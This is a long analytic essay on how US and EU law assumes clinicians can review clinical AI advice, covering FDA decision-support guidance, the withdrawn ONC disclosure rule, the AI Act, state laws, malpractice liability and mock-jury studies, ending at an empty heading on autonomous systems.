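Researchers have rarely tested whether clinicians know what data their software was trained on or how often it is wrong. Yet several parts of American and European law rely on professionals being able to find this out and act on it. In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device, partly because clinicians are expected to be able to check its advice. In the European Union, the AI Act will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

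### Software that is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Congress exempted some of this software in December 2016. The exemption for decision support is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which govinfo publishes. Lawyers usually divide it into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

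1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

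Software like that in the mammography and colonoscopy trials fails the first criterion because it analyzes images. It therefore remains a medical device, even if a doctor can easily check a marked spot by looking again.

The fourth criterion contains the assumption about the user, but Congress worded it in terms of what the software is intended for. A maker can meet it by building software whose suggestions a clinician could check, without showing that any clinician does. The software doesn't become a device even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without checking it.

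FDA can bring an exempt function back under regulation, but only after someone notices a danger and the agency finds that using the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation, so conditions on a real ward matter at this stage.

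### What a clinician should be able to check

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and makers may find other ways to enable review.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should list the inputs and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. They should also describe the data they used in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent her own patients. With each recommendation, the software should show her relevant facts about the patient and warn her if values are missing or unexpected.

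None of this would tell her how well the software performs in her own hospital.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its users have time to assess the evidence. Despite the large amount of data, FDA would still treat the software as a device because its makers do not adequately disclose its inputs, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

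In several examples, FDA describes the professional as "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice. But software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review its basis. FDA lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device both for this reason and because the alarm gives a specific diagnostic output. Regulating such software as a device makes its safety depend less on the user checking it.

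The line between urgent and ordinary decisions is blurry. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as smoking and blood pressure, provided the software meets the other conditions. FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. But FDA's Aneesh Deoras said at a March 11 meeting for industry that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the test (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

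FDA is concerned about urgency because, it says, automation bias increases when users have no time to consider other information. The guidance supports this with one paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that users with enough time are safe from the bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their accuracy.

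### What FDA changed in 2026

The most important change is that FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or treatment directive to fail the third criterion, because it directs the professional's judgment instead of supporting it.

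One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, so a maker who relies on this policy has to decide that only one is appropriate. The clinician might want to dispute that decision, and FDA responds that she can still review, revise and finalize the recommendation.

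In the trial with 101 radiologists, those who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong advice far more often than those who saw only one. This suggests that the old preference for lists may not have protected users much from uncritical use, even though a list gives a clinician options to compare. However, the trial included few wrong diagnoses, and FDA would regulate software for reading scans in any case.

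FDA also changed how it treats urgency. Software for time-critical decisions used to fail the third criterion automatically. FDA now mostly considers urgency under the fourth, along with how far the software automates the task, although National Law Review points out that some of the old language remains, perhaps by oversight. The change makes sense, because a recommendation can be a genuine suggestion and still arrive too late for anyone to check. A maker might now argue that a clinician can review a well-designed screen in seconds. FDA encourages such screens to some extent through new advice to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader.

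FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can use the screen. When Deoras was asked at the March meeting what kind of evidence would be suitable, he said that FDA had no specific recommendations but might request such tests if it doubted that a product met the fourth criterion. Companies can also ask FDA whether their product is a device, though they have little reason to if they feel sure of the answer.

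### A language model that cites its sources

The FDA has no separate test for language models. Deoras said at the meeting that software with a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations.

A tool that answers doctors' typed questions and cites medical literature can meet the first criterion as long as it works from text and doesn't interpret scans or heart tracings. Guidelines and peer-reviewed studies count as medical information under the second. The third criterion restricts the tool to professionals, because FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. The fourth is harder to apply, because a citation may not show the basis of an answer.

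Suppose a doctor asks about blood thinners for a patient with kidney disease, and the tool recommends a reduced dose and cites a trial. She can read the trial to check whether it supports the recommendation and included patients like hers. But she cannot learn from the citation whether the tool left out three other trials with different results, or whether it would have answered differently if she had phrased the question another way.

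The FDA's closest example is a program that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The user sees how the makers selected the studies, which details from the patient's record the program used in its search, and which studies matched the patient most closely. She also gets the full reports and a short summary of each study's strength. A language model that provides only a few links falls well short of this. One that shows how it searched, how strong each study is, and how it was developed and tested has a much better case.

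The network could still qualify despite being opaque. FDA recommends that makers summarize the general approach, which can include machine learning, in enough detail for the user. It doesn't ask them to trace each word of an answer through the model. A doctor could therefore have what FDA considers an adequate basis for checking a recommendation even if nobody knows exactly how the model produced it.

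A clinician may not have time to check the studies that an answer cites. Checking five studies for three minutes each takes 15 minutes, and a clinical officer in Nairobi may have only 10 to 12 minutes for the whole visit. A clinician with that little time will probably open one study or none.

A doctor can also use the same tool to ask about next month's diet or about a child who is having a seizure now. FDA's test starts from the intended use, so the maker can declare that the tool is not for emergencies, but the doctor can still type the question about the seizure into the same text box.

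### The disclosure rule that Washington withdrew

For almost two years, users also received information about predictive tools under another federal rule, whether or not the tools were medical devices. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies electronic record systems, created the rule as part of a larger regulation, HTI-1.

According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on the personal blog Nonalgorithmic, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, what risks it has and how its makers will maintain it. The makers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered tools supplied as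 part of the certified software, so a hospital could not count on it for a program bought separately.

More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians had certified software. The government said in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* that the disclosures would let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety. But a doctor with four predictive tools in her record system would have had to read 124 entries before she could compare the tools.

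In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

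ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It had planned to abolish 34 of the 60 certification criteria but abolished only 14. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule still removes all the source attributes, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

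No trial appears to show that such labels help clinicians catch errors, which supports ONC's point about clinical utility. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to remove it, and few people had studied its effects. Hospital staff could also read the labels on clinicians' behalf. Five staff spending two hours each on a tool's source attributes would take 10 hours, compared with about 167 hours for 500 clinicians spending 20 minutes each. The hospital association wanted to keep the rule, which suggests that buyers valued the information.

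Hospitals can still demand it in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably get it, but a small clinic may have to accept what the vendor offers. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers may still have duties under FDA rules and laws against discrimination. FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion also overlap with the source attributes, so a maker who wants the exemption has a reason to keep publishing much of the same information.

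### What the AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical software that uses AI is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk in their own right, including emergency triage of patients. It excludes programs that only apply rules written entirely by people, so it would not cover a simple sum like the Phoenix score.

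The Act calls the maker of a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. A hospital is normally the deployer of the systems its clinicians use. Four of the Act's articles concern what those clinicians understand.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. In its 2024 wording, it requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, given the staff's training, the setting and the people affected. A hospital could therefore reasonably teach a radiologist and a receptionist different things. Article 4 doesn't require an exam or a minimum number of training hours.

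Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of patients and give relevant information about its data. A hospital would therefore receive much of the information that the American source attributes contained.

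Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers have to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene or stop it.

The law treats over-reliance as a normal tendency of competent people, which is unusually realistic for a legal text. But making users aware of it is a modest goal. In the trial that tried to help physicians notice bad advice, the group that did better also received a separate warning light for every case. A general warning in the manual would be much easier to provide but probably less effective.

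Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The last two are easy to overlook. A nurse may know that an alarm is wrong but lack the authority to silence it without calling a doctor, or lack support because she has 12 other patients waiting.

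### When the European duties apply

Most of this does not apply in hospitals yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. Duties for uses that the Act lists itself, such as emergency triage, now begin on December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, now begin on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027.

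Articles 13, 14 and 26 will therefore not bind the makers and users of most diagnostic software until August 2028. Even then, the articles will generally apply to systems already on the market only if the makers significantly change the design. A hospital could keep using an older program for years under the device rules alone.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. In its draft of the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing the employers' duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Hospitals should check the amended wording before planning training around the 2024 text.

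### Laws that reserve the decision to a human

Some US states are more direct and specify which decisions a licensed human must make. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide for a health insurer whether care is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law does not change how treating clinicians may use decision support.

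California does not set a minimum time for the review. If an insurer gives its physician 60 files an hour, with the software's suggested denial at the top of each, she has one minute per file to consider everything the law lists. She will also never meet the patient, so she can't notice anything about the patient that isn't in the file.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. She is better placed than the insurer's physician to spot a bad suggestion because she knows the client, but she may still approve a plausible plan that she would not have written.

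Both laws ensure that a qualified person takes part. They do much less to ensure that she disagrees when she should.

### Who is this user?

The table sets out the user that each text has in mind.

| Text | Who has the duty | What the user should be able to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Makers who want the exemption | Review the basis of a recommendation and apply her own judgment | In force, with new guidance since January |
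| Source attributes | Makers of certified record software | Assess whether a predictive tool is fair, valid and safe | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Makers and hospitals | Know enough about AI for her job | Applied from February 2025; Commission proposed to soften it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Makers | Interpret the output, know its limits and disregard it | From August 2028 for medical devices |
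| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals | Oversee the system with enough training, authority and support | From August 2028 for medical devices |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | Judge medical necessity from the individual patient's case | In force |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapists | Review and approve AI-written treatment plans | In force |

Few clinicians in the available studies resemble the user the law assumes. Many knew little about AI, and those in Nairobi had little time and perhaps little freedom to disagree.

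Regulators can reasonably reply that these texts set duties rather than describe clinicians. If boxes block a fire exit, the owner has broken the building code, but that doesn't show the code was unrealistic. Similarly, software whose basis an ordinary doctor can't review should fail the FDA's test, and a hospital that gives its overseers no time or training breaches Article 26. If lawmakers assumed that users were ignorant and hurried, software makers would have less reason to disclose anything and hospitals would have less reason to train anybody.

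This defense works well for Article 26, because the duty falls on the organization that controls staffing and workload. It works less well for the American exemption, because a maker of exempt software can conclude that clinicians are able to review its advice without asking any of them to try. It does not help with the source attributes, because after December 28 the clinician will need the information just as much, but the maker of her record system will no longer have that duty to supply it.

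Makers and regulators could test the assumption fairly cheaply. Suppose 40 clinicians each judge 10 written cases with the software's advice, and the advice is wrong in two of the cases. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also see the screen that explains the basis for the advice. Each group then has 40 chances to reject wrong advice. If the group without the screen rejects it 12 times and the group with the screen rejects it 13 times, the maker has very little evidence that the screen enables clinicians to review the advice. If the group with the screen rejects it 30 times, and accepts good advice as often as the other group does, the maker's claim is much more believable. FDA could describe a test like this in its next guidance, and European hospitals have until August 2028 to try it on their own staff.

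## Who answers when a shared decision harms a patient?

Suppose a child dies of sepsis after the hospital's sepsis alarm did not go off. The developer had trained the alarm's model on adults and mentioned this on page 40 of the manual. The hospital bought it for its adult wards, and a manager later switched it on for the children's ward. A nurse said that the child had gone limp, but the doctor saw no alert and decided to wait until morning. All of them contributed to the death, and each can blame someone else.

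The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in writing about government officials. People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might go wrong. Here the developer knew the model's limits but not where the hospital was using it. The manager controlled where it ran but hadn't read page 40. The doctor could have started antibiotics but didn't know how little the alarm's silence meant for a child.

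A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn from data create such gaps, because neither the maker nor the user can predict their behavior well enough to answer for it. The invented case would be a true gap only if the child had died even though everyone had acted reasonably, but an investigator with enough time could find several people who should have done better.

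Cases where no one is responsible are probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests. A developer can't predict which children a model will miss, but tests show roughly how many. If a model's sensitivity is 80 percent, anyone who has read the test results should expect it to miss about 10 of 50 septic children. Whoever released or installed the model accepted those misses, and has to explain why the benefits justified them and what other safeguards were in place to catch those children.

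### Does the final say settle the matter?

A simpler reply is that no gap exists because the clinician makes the final decision. Smith, Birchley and Ives describe this view in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* before rejecting it. In this view, the clinician in charge collects advice from colleagues and computers, checks it for errors and decides, and she is responsible for any error she misses. Software companies have reason to like this arrangement. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do".

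Smith and colleagues answer that the clinician often can't find the error. She can ask a colleague how he reached his conclusion, but she may have no way to find out how the software reached its own. Hospitals also buy such software because it can process more information than she can, so a recommendation that surprises her may be a mistake or may be right for reasons she couldn't see. Smith and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term, because she absorbs the blame and protects the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

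Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call the clinician a "liability sink" because she draws liability away from people whose earlier decisions she couldn't control, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine part. In their project, British hospital clinicians held simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth with actors as patients. The mock AI tools ranged from those that only displayed information to those that made recommendations. Clinicians and actors all expected the clinician to be liable, whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect rather than of what courts would decide, but clinicians act on their expectations.

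Radiologists seem more divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

The liability-sink argument doesn't excuse every mistake. If an alert plainly shows another patient's name, a doctor who acts on it can't blame the developer for her failure to read it. But she has a much better excuse if the model learned only from adults and nobody told her. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would have "less bite" if systems could give explanations that doctors understood, though they doubt this will happen as the software grows more complex. The trial with 101 radiologists gives their doubt some support, since explanations did not make the radiologists less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

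Hospitals usually pay for their employees' negligence, but Smith and colleagues argue that blame still matters because a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and private life even if she pays nothing. A company that never pays for its errors also has less reason to prevent them.

### Right or wrong, followed or overruled

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally must show that the clinician was at fault and that the fault caused harm. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists the same requirements for claims against radiologists in Europe. Fault means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A court therefore can't decide the case solely on whether the machine was right.

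| | The clinician follows the advice | The clinician overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | Seldom any harm to sue over | Liable if a competent clinician would have followed it |
| The advice was wrong | Liable if a competent clinician would have noticed the error | Seldom any harm to sue over |

Almost all the legal risk comes from two of the four situations. A clinician who follows wrong advice can't defend herself merely by saying that it came from the software. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a trade article that takes the insurers' side, warns that she is especially exposed to liability if she skipped an examination on an AI's advice that it was unnecessary. But she isn't negligent just because the advice was wrong. If a careful colleague would have missed the error too, the patient may lose the case.

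If a clinician overrules correct advice, the patient's lawyer can show the jury an alert that might have saved the patient. Medical Protection, a British organization that defends doctors, says this leaves clinicians "in a bind" (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). They risk a claim whether they reject good advice or accept bad advice, and they may have little idea how the system reached it.

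The standard of care also favors ordinary treatment. Suppose a system recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug, the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient dies. Most of her colleagues would have done the same, so she has a good defense even if the high dose would have worked. Laypeople may be less forgiving. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes a March 2020 experiment that recruited 2,000 Americans. They read about a physician whose patient had ovarian cancer and whose AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose. Participants judged the physician more favorably if he accepted standard advice than if he rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgment of him.

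What counts as ordinary treatment can change. If most radiologists come to act on a reliable system's alerts, a radiologist who ignores an alert will find that decision harder to defend. Braun and colleagues similarly expect the burden of proof to shift.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts know of few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. One of the few related cases is a wrongful-death suit in Alabama about software that screened for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the court did not hold the developer liable because its license agreement gave doctors the final say on medical decisions. Patients don't normally see or negotiate such agreements. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim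 that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do, so the Alabama result may not be typical.

Injuries could be common even though precedents are scarce, because most malpractice claims settle out of court and the first lawsuits over a new technology can take years to arrive. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI.

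### What mock juries decide

Researchers have therefore turned to mock trials. The best-known experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. In one case a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other a radiologist missed a lung abnormality and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or weren't told its error rate.

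When the AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with about 56 percent when the case didn't mention AI and 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed. In the lung case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer, again a larger share than when the AI had missed it.

Disagreement from the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreement helped her. The drop from 56 to 50 percent could easily be due to chance, since at most about 270 people read each version. If these verdicts resemble real ones, a radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit has a good reason to agree with the machine.

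Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the plaintiff fell from half to a third once they learned its false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong). Information about the AI's errors also helped the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as "magic" and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

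That may be part of it, but jurors can also draw sensible conclusions from the AI's output. If the software found the bleed, the bleed was presumably visible. If software that rarely misses bleeds missed this one, it was probably hard to see. But jurors can't tell from one alert how many false ones the radiologist has to deal with. In the earlier example, a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity produced 180 alerts among 1,000 emergency patients, and half of them were false. The trial is about the one alert she wrongly dismissed, but she may have looked at it as carefully as the dozens she rightly dismissed that month.

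Radiologists were judged in hindsight long before AI. In a passage quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI alert makes the radiologist's position worse because the AI had pointed out the abnormality before the harm occurred. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images.

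In a second study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein's group asked whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, she wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when she read it twice.

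The difference between 75 and 53 percent is large, although the university slightly overstates it by saying jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the single reader. The actual figure is about 42 percent. Participants gave the radiologist who read twice credit for care that made no difference to this patient, which is fair if the question is how careful she was. But more than half still found against her, and AJMC (2026), the news site of the American Journal of Managed Care, notes that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

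All of these people read a short description and answered questions. A real jury hears expert witnesses for both sides and then debates their testimony, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy because only one thing changed at a time.

### How fear of blame changes the decision

These verdicts can affect patients even if their clinician is never sued. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He and Bernstein expect radiologists to order more follow-up scans to protect themselves.

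Suppose a radiologist reviewing the 180 alerts in the example would normally dismiss 80 of the 90 false ones and, by mistake, 2 of the 90 correct ones. If fear of a lawsuit makes her order a second scan for all 82, she finds 2 more bleeds but also scans 80 patients who didn't need it. Forty unnecessary scans may well be worthwhile to find one brain bleed, but they would be a waste for a finding that would seldom have harmed anyone. She has little reason to treat the two kinds of finding differently, because she gets all the legal protection while the patients bear the anxiety and somebody else pays the bill.

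Fear of blame can also lead a clinician to give up her own judgment. If she yields to the software in every disagreement because yielding is legally safer, her judgment doesn't change any decisions. She may instead be more afraid of being blamed for following a machine, and if she never yields for that reason, the software has no effect on what she decides. The more blame attaches to one kind of error, the less her choices depend on which answer looks right.

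A little evidence suggests that keeping a record of the AI's advice makes radiologists more inclined to agree with it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study, included four chest X-rays with an abnormality that the AI had wrongly labeled normal. Radiologists missed 2.7 percent of these abnormalities without AI, 33.0 percent when they expected the AI's result to stay in the patient's file, and 26.7 percent when they expected it to be deleted. The wrong advice clearly made radiologists miss more abnormalities. The difference between keeping and deleting the result is consistent with radiologists fearing a recorded disagreement, but with only four X-rays the confidence intervals overlap widely.

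### Who should pay?

Smith and colleagues want clinicians and developers to share moral responsibility according to what each could foresee. They distinguish prospective responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, from retrospective responsibility, blame for harm that has occurred. In the invented sepsis case, the developer could foresee that hospitals might use the model on children, and should have displayed the warning more prominently than on page 40. The doctor could foresee that a limp child might be seriously ill, whether or not the alarm sounded. This is a sensible way to divide blame, but it doesn't settle how much money a court should order each to pay.

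The AMA proposes something similar for the law. In October 2026, it published a framework that assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. It followed this with a brief on liability on October 29. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where and how they use the software, and physicians for the judgment they can "meaningfully exercise", in the words of Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can leave a hospital that buys the software paying the vendor's legal costs and damages.

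On November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy also covers physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline its recommendation. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for harm caused by that product's errors. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

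Compulsory insurance ensures that a small company can pay if it loses a lawsuit. Insurers would probably also ask for test results before setting a price, so they could do some of a regulator's work. But an insurer pays only what its customer owes. In the Alabama case, the developer owed nothing, so insurance wouldn't have helped the family.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product has to compensate an injured person even if the maker was not negligent. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce what they owe the patient by showing that a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm, so a developer could hardly repeat the Alabama defense. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, which is also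 the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can see how it works. The directive therefore allows courts to order a maker to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Better records would also help. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that logs the probability of every option at each step and can run a case again with one test result removed. In the four cases where the system was confident but wrong, the paper traces the error to a single imaging report. A court would still have to decide whether someone should have questioned that report.

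A wrong answer doesn't prove that a tool is defective. If a tool misses 10 of 100 brain bleeds, as its maker said it would, and still finds more than doctors do without it, a court may decide that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If so, and if the radiologist was also careful, the patient has no claim against the maker or the radiologist, which is the closest the law comes to a real responsibility gap.

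England and Wales have no equivalent rule. Phillips explains that courts there have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although an AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, would probably count. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that advises on technology law, points out that negligence is more flexible, because a court can ask who owed the patient a duty and which of them fell short. This helps when many parties were involved, but the patient has to pay lawyers to find out who was responsible.

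| Rule or proposal | If she followed wrong advice | If she overruled right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | She or her hospital pays if she should have noticed | She or her hospital pays if she should have followed it |
| AMA policy | The vendor pays if the product was defective; whoever required its use may also pay | She is protected |
| EU directive | The maker pays if the product was defective; she may still be negligent | Nothing changes, since the advice was right |

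### The case against a shield

The AMA's protection for overrides could leave patients with nobody to sue. If the system correctly warned of a brain bleed and the radiologist ignored it, the product had no defect and the vendor owes nothing. If the law also protects the radiologist, an injured patient gets no compensation, even if the radiologist closed the alert without looking at the scan. Legislators could limit the protection to reasonable overrides, but a clinician who acts reasonably already has a good defense against a negligence claim, so the limited protection would mostly spare her the uncertainty of a trial.

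The protection for physicians who use a product "as intended" has a different weakness, because vendors write the instructions and can require clinicians to verify every recommendation. A doctor who misses an error then hasn't used the product as intended, so she loses the protection when she needs it. But if the protection covered even doctors who never check, they would have less reason to check, and patients would lose a safeguard. Smith and colleagues say that developers take less care when someone else carries the responsibility, and there is no reason to think that this applies only to developers.

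Patients may also want an explanation from a person. Nonalgorithmic makes this point about a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. The bill would license companies to provide care through AI and protect the physician each company names as its medical director. A state can fine a company or withdraw its license, whereas it can examine and discipline a physician and ask her to explain her choice. The AMA's policy would preserve more of this oversight of physicians, since protection from lawsuits need not stop a medical board from disciplining them.

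The AMA represents physicians, so it predictably wants others to pay, but its argument is strong where a hospital requires the software and the physician can't verify what went into it. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A hospital that chose the software and connected it to the patient record could find such a fault far more easily than the physician.

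The mock juries suggest a smaller remedy than a liability shield for the radiologist who dismissed a correct alert. Courts could let jurors hear how often the system's alerts are false in her hospital. The patient could still bring a claim, and she would still be liable if she had been careless. This would only work if someone had already measured the error rate, and many hospitals have not.

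## What changes when the system acts instead of advising?

A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert could have acted on it. If the system acts without asking her, she can influence the outcome only by setting its limits beforehand or checking its actions afterwards. Regulators have already allowed a few systems to work in roughly this way.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No eye doctor looks at the photographs first. The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

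Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, published the main trial with colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. In 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 people without it. The misses matter more, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a patient who returns a year later gets another chance at detection. The system also decides very little, since a specialist examines everyone it refers before treatment.

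### Insulin within a doctor's limits

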